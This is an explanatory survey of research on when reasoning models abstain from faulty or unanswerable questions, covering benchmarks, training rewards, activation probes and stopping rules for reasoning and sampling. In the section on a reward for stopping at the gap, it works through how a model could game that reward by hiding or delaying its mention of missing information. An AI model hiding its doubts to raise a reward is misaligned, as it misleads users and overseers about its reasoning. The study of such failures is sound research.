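When a question has a right answer, a selective system only has to estimate how likely the model is to have found it. When a question has no definite answer as asked, the model has to notice a fault in the question itself. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, use a problem about a 36-minute payphone call. The price drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem leaves out the price before that. If the missing price is r dollars a minute, the call costs

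16r + 20 × 0.20 = 16r + 4 dollars.

Nothing in the problem determines r. A model that assumes 25 cents gets $8.00, and one that assumes 30 cents gets $8.80.

The multiplication is correct in both cases, so the model's confidence in the result may not reveal that it assumed the price. Once the model has written "$8.00" in its reasoning, it assigns a high probability to that figure as the final answer. If asked whether $8.00 is correct, it may only recheck the multiplication. Repeated sampling helps if the model assumes different prices across samples, because the totals will differ. But if 25 cents is the obvious guess, most samples may give $8.00.

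The exact penalty for a mistake also matters less than usual, because every definite answer is wrong. Under the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues propose, abstaining is therefore best whenever mistakes are penalized at all. A model that gives a price has either failed to detect the fault in the question or detected it and answered anyway.

Tests of this ability usually report abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that declines every question has a recall of 100%, so recall is hard to interpret without the share of answerable questions that the model wrongly declines.

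### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions fall into six scenarios.

| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
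| Stale information | What is the audience score of a television series' latest season? |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor of today? |
| Underspecified context | Which of two students wants to study science, if the text mentions only that both met a counsellor? |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss a basketball tournament? |

The stale questions do have answers, but those answers changed after the models' training data ended. Asking for a missing detail or correcting a false premise also counts as abstention.

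Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in existing mathematics and science problems. One school mathematics problem became "How many bolts in total does it take?" s1.1, a newer version of s1-32B, treated this as a question about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

Another shortened problem asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground. It offers four possible speeds, but gives neither the ladder's length L nor the speed v at which its foot moves away from the wall. The answer is

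v√(L² − 9) / 3,

so suitable values of L and v will produce any of the four options. s1.1 soon noticed that the length was missing. It then tried several lengths, including 5 and 6 metres, and finally worked backwards from the options. When its reasoning budget ran out, it chose 6√2 metres a second, although it had just remarked that this would be very fast.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, and the table gives average results for six of them. R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a reasoning model built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 is a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5 32B.

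| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Abstention recall was 20 percentage points lower in one reasoning model than in its parent model and 28 points lower in the other. The average drop was 24 points, or about 35% of the parent models' correct abstentions, though the paper reports it as 24%. The drop also occurred on mathematics and science questions, the subjects in which reasoning models do best. But reasoning doesn't inevitably cause this drop, because OpenAI's o1 abstained almost as often as its non-reasoning GPT-4o.

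Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

To test longer reasoning within one model, Kirichenko and colleagues stopped s1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and made it answer. As the budget grew, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention recall did not improve on the shortened school problems and fell on a separate set of altered word problems. R1-Distill-Llama-70B also became more accurate and abstained less on science and harder mathematics. On the easier problems it often stopped before 512 tokens, so the larger budgets changed little.

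The results for o1 were mixed. Its recall on science questions was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On harder mathematics it fell from 71% to 68%, and on school mathematics it stayed at about 95%.

Kirichenko and colleagues may have lowered the reasoning models' recall by adding the words "Final Answer" after the reasoning to get a final answer from s1.1 and R1-Distill-Llama-70B. A model whose reply starts with these words is probably less likely to ask how long the ladder is. The researchers describe no such addition for the models without reasoning.

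The scoring is also imperfect, because the small Llama model that judged whether each response was an abstention matched human labels 88% of the time. Those labels covered only two non-reasoning models. The judge's prompt also included whether the question called for abstention, which could have biased its judgments. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain gaps of 20 and 28 points, but they could affect the smaller changes between budgets.

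### Doubts that disappear from the answer

s1.1's reasoning about the ladder was typical. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, so recall rose. But precision, the share of abstentions that are appropriate, fell, particularly for s1.1, because the model also voices doubts while solving perfectly good problems. An operator therefore can't just search the reasoning for doubt and withhold the answer whenever there is some.

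A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, restored some of the lost abstentions. It told models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a false assumption. Recall rose for models with and without reasoning, with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix how a model reasons about uncertainty, but the gain shows that the models could recognize more faulty questions than they normally acted on.

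Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 to find out where in training the problem arises. Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. In the first stage, the model imitates example responses. In the second, it learns from people's preferences between responses. The third uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that software can check, mainly in mathematics.

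Recall in the 70-billion-parameter version was 49% before these stages, then 57%, 67% and 66% after each in turn. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it went from 44% to 43%, 53% and 51%. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, lowered recall by only one or two points. The first stage lowered the smaller model's recall more sharply on questions with an underspecified context, perhaps because the example responses included few such questions. Tülu's training data also included examples from one of the benchmark's sources, which may have inflated its recall elsewhere.

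### Tests of newer models

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, and the two open reasoning models could use at most about 4,000 tokens for reasoning. Arena, which compares AI models, has since run 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting on BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48% each, and GPT-4o mini 2%.

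Models that used more reasoning tokens did not reliably reject more nonsense questions. In most model families other than Anthropic's, extended reasoning lowered the rejection rate. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, and that other training choices explain Claude's lead. Every question in the test is nonsense, so it can't measure whether a model wrongly rejects sensible questions.

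In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on findings from Arctic research and asked each in two forms to check for excessive caution. In one form, the options were the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one. Eight models answered each form three times at high reasoning effort. The last column is an estimate calculated from the published results.

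| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed | Accuracy of the answers given when the right answer was listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
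| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only five points on average, and only the increases for Astra and Fable 5.1 were clearly more than chance. A model that hasn't learned the finding can't identify every option as wrong, so its abstention should rise only slightly. But this can't fully explain Astra's results, because Astra chose the right answer on about 34% of the questions when it was available, yet its abstention rose by only 11 points when it wasn't. Astra probably picked a wrong option instead of abstaining on most of the questions it had got right.

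Astra was therefore very good at choosing which answerable questions to answer, but much worse at rejecting a faulty set of options. However, language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible. All the models ran at high effort, so the experiment doesn't show whether less reasoning would have helped.

### People and reasoning models

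*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with people and with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which lack the extra training in reasoning. Many of the questions are school mathematics problems with one quantity removed, and the rest come from AbstentionBench. The fault is harder to spot in these mathematics problems than in AbstentionBench's shortened ones, which often lose all their numbers.

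The researchers recruited 126 people and analysed the answers of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person decided whether each of six questions was answerable, then typed either the answer or an explanation of what was missing. People recognized unanswerable questions well above chance, though less reliably than answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both types.

Seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters all abstained less reliably than people, even though their prompt warned that information might be missing and told them to stop reasoning once they noticed a gap. They wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, and probably more. The comparison somewhat favored people, who saw an example of each type beforehand and had to press a button to say whether each question was answerable. Having to make that choice directed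 their attention to the fault, whereas the models could go straight to solving the problem.

The instruction-tuned models did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the reverse was true of the reasoning models. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this difference to reasoning training, but some of it could come from better answers to the answerable questions rather than from fewer abstentions.

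According to a judge model, reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. The judge read the reasoning one sentence at a time and marked the first sentence that described something as missing. It was 87% accurate on hand-labelled sentences, with equal weight given to sentences that did and did not mention a gap. Even a fairly accurate judge is likely to mark a sentence wrongly early in a long text. If it wrongly marks one ordinary sentence in ten, for example, it will on average mark one by the tenth sentence, even if the model has noticed nothing. The models may therefore have identified the gap later than the first quarter.

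### A reward for stopping at the gap

Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a training reward to discourage the reasoning that follows this point. If the reasoning has n sentences and the k-th is the first to identify missing information, the wasted share is

e = (n − k) / n.

The reward for the response is

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5e,

where a is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. On an unanswerable question, the correct response is to abstain. If the judge finds no mention of missing information, e is zero. It checks only the first 1,000 tokens.

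Training uses a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same question, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table gives an example with four possible responses to the payphone problem.

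| Response | n | k | e | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the gap and soon abstains | 12 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Notices the gap, carries on, then abstains | 40 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Notices the gap but answers $8.00 | 40 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.13 | −1.47 |
| Never mentions the gap and answers $8.00 | 40 | none | 0 | 0.50 | −0.15 |

A correct response always earns more than 0.5 and an incorrect one never does, so the model can't gain by giving up correctness for brevity. But as the last two rows show, a model that invents a price anyway earns more if it never mentions that the price is missing. It could also raise its reward by mentioning the missing price later. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked whether mentions moved later and found that the first one generally stayed in about the same place or moved earlier.

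Three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion were trained on a set of questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable. After training, abstention rose by 14.7% on average according to the paper's summary, or by 17.5 percentage points according to its results section. Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by three points.

They also trained the same models with two simpler rewards. One rewarded only correct responses, including correct abstentions, and the other also penalized length. The next table shows abstention recall on *AbstentionBench*, excluding subjective and false-premise questions, and the average reasoning length on unanswerable questions across both tests.

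| Training reward | Abstention recall | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 69% | 1,261 |
| Correctness and stopping at the gap | 77% | 591 |
| Correctness only | 85% | 1,170 |
| Correctness and a length penalty | 84% | 243 |

Rewarding only correctness raised recall the most, although it barely shortened the reasoning. On subjective and false-premise questions, it achieved 73% recall, compared with 61% for the new reward. On school mathematics problems with a missing quantity, average recall was about 70% with either reward. The new reward preserved accuracy better on *AbstentionBench*'s answerable questions and used less compute. But the improvement in abstention seems to come mainly from rewarding correct abstentions, not from discouraging long reasoning.

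### Recognition without abstention

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that models detect a flaw in a problem even when they fail to abstain. They gave five open reasoning models altered competition mathematics problems, such as one that uses an operation without defining it. They told the models to answer "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, and limited each response to 10,000 tokens.

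Many failures were unfinished responses rather than wrong answers. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 17% of the unanswerable test problems, invented an answer to 28%, and reached the token limit without a conclusion on the other 55%, often repeating the same attempts. Qwen3-8B abstained on 47%, invented an answer to 17%, and reached no conclusion on 36%. An unfinished response wastes compute but doesn't mislead the user. If a system forces an answer when the budget runs out, the model may invent one.

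Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed responses at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the responses that would have run out of tokens, the model correctly abstained at least once. This test is generous because the model had many chances in each response to write "I don't know". The models could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, but the request for an explanation revealed that it was unanswerable.

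A test on the models' internal activations avoids these difficulties. Liu and colleagues trained probes on activations from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most could tell the two types apart more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Longer reasoning therefore gave the models more information about whether a problem was solvable, but they often did not use it.

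Li and Gu measured this failure directly in Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. Its reasoning explicitly identified the fault in nearly four fifths of the unanswerable questions, but the model still gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of those. These questions make up about a third of all the unanswerable ones and account for most of the model's failures to abstain.

They then taught the model to act on what it had noticed, using a method called self-distillation and a single training problem, the payphone call. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, received an instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it was not. The model in training, the student, received only the problem and wrote 32 responses at each step. At every token of a response, the method compared the probabilities that the two copies gave to each possible next token v:

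D = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. Suppose the student is about to write either "assume", with probability 0.8, or "cannot", with 0.2, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. Then D is 0.53, and it would be zero if the two agreed. Training lowers the average of D over the response, which moves the student towards the teacher's more cautious choices. It requires no labels or correct answers.

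After ten training steps, Qwen3-4B abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science, up from 47.0%. The instruction alone, without training, raised the rate to 74.8%. After training, the model ignored 4.5% of the faults it recognized, down from 42.7%. A probe fitted to the original model's activations detected unanswerable questions equally well before and after training, with an AUROC of about 0.96. Training therefore made the model more likely to abstain when it recognized a fault, but no better at recognizing faults.

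Training made the model slightly too cautious. It wrongly declined 3.2% of answerable questions, up from zero, and its accuracy on them fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. An 8-billion-parameter version improved about as much, but training a 1.7-billion-parameter version raised abstention less than the instruction did. The payphone problem also worked better than the six other unanswerable problems Li and Gu compared it with from the same collection, two of which had almost no effect. All the models belong to the Qwen3 family, so it isn't clear whether larger or different models would respond the same way.

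### Length or training

Li and Gu's comparisons of different training problems show that reasoning length and abstention can change independently, so shortening a model's reasoning does not necessarily stop it from answering faulty questions. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training problem | Abstention recall | Average tokens on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 4,524 |
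| Payphone call with the first price missing | 86.1% | 2,117 |
| Payphone call with the first price restored | 45.8% | 2,067 |
| Five short scenarios without numbers (average of five separate runs) | 76.7% | 5,001 |

Training on the complete payphone problem halved the length of the model's responses without increasing abstention. Training on short scenarios with missing information greatly increased abstention but made responses slightly longer on average, partly because some never finished.

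When the probe signals an unanswerable problem, Liu and colleagues' full method reminds the model not to make assumptions and ends its reasoning early. They also tested each step alone. Ending the reasoning early made Qwen3-8B more likely to commit to a response, whether an abstention (59% of the unanswerable problems, up from 47%) or an invented answer (30%, up from 17%). With only the reminder, it abstained on 74% and invented answers to 14%.

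The probe may add little when the prompt already clearly tells the model to abstain if information is missing. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tried this method on Qwen3-4B with such a prompt, abstention stayed at 79%, and the model wrongly declined a third of the answerable questions.

Training explains the drops in abstention better than length does, but the evidence doesn't identify reinforcement learning on checkable answers as the cause. That stage lowered Tülu's recall by only one or two points. The two reasoning models with the large drops in *AbstentionBench* were trained mainly to imitate worked solutions, not directly on such a reward. And when Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded only correct responses but included many unanswerable questions, abstention rose. A likely cause is that models practise reasoning almost entirely on problems that have answers, so they learn to answer every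 problem. Training the same model several times with the same reward, varying only the share of unanswerable questions, would test this more firmly.

Reasoning length may still matter for a model that has learned this habit. Early in its reasoning, s1.1 identified that the ladder's length was missing, then used the rest of its budget to try one invented length after another.

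## Deciding when to go on, answer or give up

With a fixed reasoning budget, every question gets the same amount of reasoning, although some need only a few steps and others never yield an answer. A system can instead decide after each stretch of reasoning, or each new sample, whether to continue, answer or abstain. This is an optimal stopping problem.

### A price for each token

Suppose a mistake loses c points, as before, and the next block of reasoning costs k points. If the current answer has probability p of being right, the value of the system's position is

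V = max{0, p − c(1 − p), E[V′] − k},

where V′ is the value after the next block and E averages over what that block might bring.

In one example, c = 3, so the best threshold is 0.75, and k = 0.05 for 1,000 tokens. The system's current answers to two questions each have a 60% chance of being right. Answering either question now would score −0.6 on average.

On the first question, a mathematics problem, the system would use the next block to check the result by a second method. The check succeeds with probability 0.6, raising p to 0.95 and making an answer worth 0.80. Otherwise p falls to 0.075 and the system abstains. After subtracting 0.05 points for the extra block, continuing is worth 0.6 × 0.80 − 0.05, or 0.43. The second question is about a half-remembered birthday. More reasoning would move p to 0.65 or 0.55, and the system would abstain in both cases. If later blocks would do no better,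 continuing would only lose 0.05 points, so the system should abstain now.

A threshold on confidence alone must treat these questions the same way, because the confidence is the same. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, even when p is known exactly, the best fixed threshold can fall short of the best stopping rule by any factor. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are. The paper's rule learns when to stop from a penalty per token. With a penalty of 0.00001, for example, generating 1,000 more tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least one percentage point. The rule shortened reasoning on mathematics problems by 20% to 60% with little loss of accuracy, but it has no option to abstain.

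*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) penalizes delay instead, multiplying the reward by a discount factor at every checkpoint. If the factor is 0.95 and the chance of success is now 60%, waiting for one more checkpoint is worthwhile only if it raises that chance to at least 63.2%. Success means choosing the action the model would choose after its full reasoning, so the rule saves time but doesn't correct the model's mistakes.

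*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for giving up. The model answers when its confidence reaches an upper threshold and gives up when its confidence is below a lower one. The lower threshold rises as the model uses tokens, so the model has to keep gaining confidence to continue. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the lower threshold saved few tokens when the model could solve three quarters of the questions. When it could solve half or fewer, many attempts with only the upper threshold ran to the token limit, and adding the lower one reduced total tokens at similar accuracy. The method also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, so a system that rarely answers can meet the limit even if most of its answers are wrong.

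### Abandoning an attempt

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov and colleagues give a right answer a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r. Setting r to 0.75 gives the same break-even point as c = 3. The rule depends on the value of the text so far,

V = P(the final answer will be right | the question and the first t tokens),

and abandons the attempt as soon as V falls below r. This value concerns the answer the model will eventually give, which may differ from the one it would give now. A model can be pursuing a wrong answer that it is likely to correct.

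To estimate the value, Davidov and colleagues let the model finish many solutions and label every token of each solution with whether the final answer was right. They train a small probe to predict that label from the activations at each token.

If the values are exact, the rule never does worse than always answering, because it only replaces an expected reward below r with r. It also never does worse than applying the same threshold once, before the reasoning starts. But it can do worse than a rule that decides later, because an attempt that looks poor may recover. Suppose r is 0.5 and the value after 50 tokens is 0.4, but by token 100 it will be either 0.8 or 0, with equal probability. The rule quits at token 50 and gets 0.5. Waiting until token 100, then continuing if the value is 0.8 and quitting if it is 0, gives an average of 0.65. The rule quits too early here because the value of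 0.4 leaves out the option to quit later. The rule also has no penalty for using more tokens, and adding one would be a reason to quit sooner.

The paper also shows that no other way of answering and abstaining earns a higher expected reward than this rule, provided that the underlying model is the best possible one. This is a very strong condition, because the best possible model, as the paper defines it, could write any text in response to any question and so would get every solvable question right. With real models, the rule can quit too early, as the example above shows.

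Davidov and colleagues tested two small models that write out their steps but have no special training in long reasoning. The table gives selective accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, when the system declined to answer 90% of them. The two middle columns show the best of three methods.

| Model | Always answering | Deciding before reasoning | Deciding at token 100 | Quitting at any token |
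|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that both models mostly get right. Declining 10% of the questions raised accuracy from about 88% to 92%, while a perfect choice of which questions to decline would have raised it to about 97%.

The most important test missing from the main comparisons is a decision made after the reasoning ends. The rule keeps checking until the last token, so it allows an answer only if the value is still high when the solution is nearly complete. Some of the gain may come from judging almost finished solutions rather than from quitting at the right moment. A single check at the end might be just as accurate, but it would save no tokens.

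The token savings are clearer. On average, the system quit in the first half of the response. When it declined 10% of the questions, it saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a system that declined before starting. When it declined 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as many. On the competition problems, a probe trained on the school problems worked nearly as well as one trained on the competition problems, though both sets are mathematics.

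### Counting expressions of doubt

Faulty questions need a different signal, because a model can be quite likely to finish a calculation based on an invented number. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for doubts in the text of the reasoning. Since some doubt is normal even on sound problems, the method tests whether doubts appear unusually often.

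Xie and colleagues took 400 school mathematics problems and removed information from a copy of each. They compared how four models reasoned about the two versions and found 102 phrases typical of reasoning about the faulty ones, such as "impossible to determine". To use the method with another model, an operator has to run that model on sound problems only, to learn how often the phrases normally occur. The software then counts the phrases every 250 tokens.

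The first of two stopping rules treats the phrases as random arrivals. If they normally come μ tokens apart, with a standard deviation of σ, and N of them appear in the first t tokens, then

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

shows how many standard deviations the count is above normal. Suppose μ and σ are both 200. After 1,000 tokens, the normal count is 5 with a standard deviation of 2.24, so 11 phrases give a Z of about 2.7. For a single check with a 5% false-alarm rate, the rule would stop at any Z above 1.64. With ten planned checks it requires about 2.57, because each check may then cause a false alarm only 0.5% of the time. This correction assumes that the checks are independent. They aren't, since each count includes the earlier ones, and Xie and colleagues present the rule as an approximation.

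The second rule, Maxwise, has a proper guarantee on its rate of false stops. For each sound problem, it records the highest density of doubt phrases at any check. With 99 such problems and a 5% limit on false stops, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these maxima. If a new sound problem comes from the same source, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. Because the maximum covers every check, the threshold needs no correction for the number of checks. The guarantee does not cover how many faulty questions the rule will catch.

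The table gives averages over 12 reasoning models. The comparison rule simply stops any response that exceeds a certain length.

| Test | Sound problems stopped, length limit | Faulty problems stopped, length limit | Sound problems stopped, Maxwise | Faulty problems stopped, Maxwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 4.5% | 32% | 5.4% | 71% |
| UMWP | 0.6% | 9% | 5.5% | 49% |
| MiP | 20.7% | 62% | 3.2% | 73% |
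| MMLU mathematics | 12.9% | 40% | 2.6% | 75% |

Without a stopping rule, the models abstained on fewer than 10% of the faulty problems in every test. Maxwise saved 41% to 70% of the tokens spent on those problems. It did worst on UMWP because many responses ended before the first check at 250 tokens. The first rule stopped work on fewer sound problems than Maxwise did, between 1% and 4%, but it also caught slightly fewer faulty ones.

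All the thresholds came from GSM8K, and three of the four tests use problems from elsewhere, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to those three. This makes the low rates of false stops encouraging. The activation probe from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* did much worse after the same change of source. With Qwen3-14B on MiP, the probe caught 94% of the faulty problems but also stopped on 40% of the sound ones, while Maxwise caught 83% and stopped on 6%.

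This method leaves the model unchanged, unlike the training reward for stopping once a model finds that information is missing. But it works only if the operator can read the reasoning, and it can't catch a model that invents a number without comment.

### Checking after every sample

With repeated sampling, the system must decide after each new answer whether to sample again, answer or abstain. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one check, made after a number of samples fixed in advance. The 95% therefore doesn't hold if the system checks after every sample and stops once the leading answer is ahead by more than two standard errors, roughly the margin of such an interval.

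Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. After t samples, the difference between their counts has a standard deviation of √t, and the rule declares a winner if the difference is at least 2√t. The rule declares a false winner 7.7% of the time if it is checked once, after 16 samples, but 21% of the time if it is checked after every sample up to the sixteenth. More than half of the errors in the second case come at the fourth sample, when all four answers agree. If sampling and checking continued without limit, the rule would eventually declare a false winner every time, because chance repeatedly pushes the difference past 2√t.

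Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, solve this by dividing the permitted error δ among all possible checks. The check after sample t gets 6δ/(π²t²), and these shares add up to no more than δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. If δ is 5%, the tenth check gets only 0.03%. For an average of t results between 0 and 1, with estimated variance s², the margin of error becomes

w = √(2s²a/t) + 7a/(3t), where a = 2 ln t + ln(π²/(3δ)).

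The second term matters when the first few samples agree. Their estimated variance is zero, so without that term the margin would also be zero, as if no uncertainty remained. In simulations that allowed a decision after two samples, the system certified a lead that was too small in about a third of runs without the term, and in none of 200,000 runs with it.

BARS applies a wider version of this margin to the lead of the most common answer over the second. If the lead is clearly large enough, the system samples until one answer comes up several times in a row, then returns the most common answer overall. If the lead is still unclear at a set point, the system tests whether the N remaining samples could settle it:

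(K − 1) exp(−Nd²/2) ≤ q.

Here K is the number of possible answers, d is the lead minus the margin, and q is the tolerated error. With two possible answers, 100 samples left and q at 5%, the test passes when d is 0.3 and fails when d is 0.2. The system uses up the budget and takes a vote if the test passes, and refuses to answer if it fails.

Certification shows only that an answer is the one the model gives most often, so it can't detect consistent mistakes. It also takes many samples. With ten possible answers, certifying a lead of 40 percentage points takes about 2,000 samples, and a lead of 80 points takes about 200. Liu and colleagues used at most 16 samples per question in their tests on language models, so they went back to a margin of two standard errors, which they checked repeatedly and without a guarantee.

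These tests used Qwen2.5-7B on 80 questions from each of two mathematics sets.

| Rule | GSM8K answered | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K samples | MATH answered | MATH accuracy | MATH samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 16 | 100% | 88.8% | 16 | 100% | 73.8% | 16 |
| Stop when a group of three agrees | 100% | 88.8% | 4.3 | 100% | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| BARS | 81.2% | 93.8% | 6.2 | 50.0% | 82.5% | 7.8 |

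The simpler stopping rule matched the full vote with fewer samples than BARS used, so BARS mainly adds the ability to refuse. It refused 15 GSM8K questions and 40 MATH questions, of which the full vote would have answered 10 and 26 correctly. Refusing them improves the score only if a wrong answer loses more than about twice what a right answer gains. The questions BARS refused were harder for the model than the ones it answered, but none of the competing rules could abstain, so the results don't show whether BARS is better than a plain threshold on agreement at the same coverage.

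A system can also use confidence to decide when to stop sampling. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) trains a model to judge its own answers without human labels. The model answers each training question many times and estimates the probability that each response is correct. The training target for an answer is its share of the total confidence. For example, if two responses of "18" have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and one response of "20" has 0.5, the target for "18" is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. After training, the system samples one response at a time and returns the first whose confidence reaches a threshold.

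With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and an average of 16 samples, this early stopping answered 83.6% of MathQA questions correctly. Taking the most confident of a fixed number of responses got 81.0%, although the later conference version, *CaTS*, gives 73.7% for this baseline. Early stopping with the untrained model's confidence got 83.4%, so the calibration training added little here, but it added six points on a counting task with a much smaller model. The method has no option to abstain, but an operator could have it abstain when no response reaches the threshold.

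If sampling stops at the first confident response, one overconfident sample can decide the answer. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) instead adds up the stated confidence of the samples that give each answer, and stops when the highest total is far enough ahead of the second.

### Trying again before abstaining

When its confidence is low, a system can also do more work on a question before declining it. An early example is *Post-Abstention* (Varshney and Baral, 2023), in which the system retries the questions it first declined and may decline them again. The paper compares the error rate after these retries with the original system's error rate at equal coverage.

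Their main method used a second model to re-examine the first model's ten most likely answers. On SQuAD, a reading test, at one threshold it raised coverage from 70% to 81%, with 24.8% of answers wrong. Lowering the original threshold to reach the same coverage would have made 25.8% wrong, so most of the extra coverage was available without a second attempt. The models were tiny by current standards, but the comparison is just as useful for reasoning models.

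Varshney and Baral also tried asking each declined question in ten wordings. Using the highest confidence from any wording produced more answers than using the average, but it also raised the error rate considerably.

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies retries to agents that search the web. After each attempt, the agent states its confidence from 0 to 100. If this is below a threshold, chosen on separate questions, the agent tries again, up to a total of ten attempts. It can start from scratch, with a summary of the last attempt, or with an instruction not to repeat its earlier answers. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online, and on a Chinese counterpart, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

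| Method | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 29.5% | 38.0% | 51.1% |
| Vote among ten attempts | 47.5% | 36.7% | 50.5% | 59.9% |
| Retry from scratch | 52.1% (3.8) | 41.3% (5.7) | 51.6% (2.3) | 59.2% (3.4) |
| Retry with a summary | 48.7% (3.3) | 40.1% (5.6) | 49.2% (2.1) | 53.4% (3.7) |
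| Retry without earlier answers | 54.5% (3.9) | 41.8% (5.7) | 54.0% (2.4) | 54.3% (3.7) |

Retrying from scratch roughly matched or beat a vote among ten attempts while using a fraction of the compute. The agents were far too confident. When they stated 90% to 94% confidence, at most 53% of their answers were right. But they were usually more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and almost every answer with a stated confidence below 70% was wrong.

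Agents given a summary were less accurate than agents starting from scratch in all four comparisons. They also searched less on their second attempt. Ou and colleagues see this as efficiency, but the agents may have relied too much on their first line of search. Ruling out earlier answers can exclude a correct one, because low-confidence answers are sometimes right. DeepSeek's first attempt was right on about half of the Chinese questions, which may be why this method did worse than starting from scratch on those questions.

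### New information or another guess

Another attempt is informative only if its result depends on whether the current answer is right. Suppose that answer has a 60% chance of being right, and a check confirms right answers 90% of the time. If the check confirms wrong answers only 10% of the time, a confirmation raises the chance to 93%. If it confirms wrong answers 80% of the time, a confirmation raises the chance only to 63%, which is still too low to answer at c = 3. A web search or a calculation by another method can behave like the first check. Having a model reread a date it recalled unreliably is more like the second, and the information limit applies however many times it rereads.

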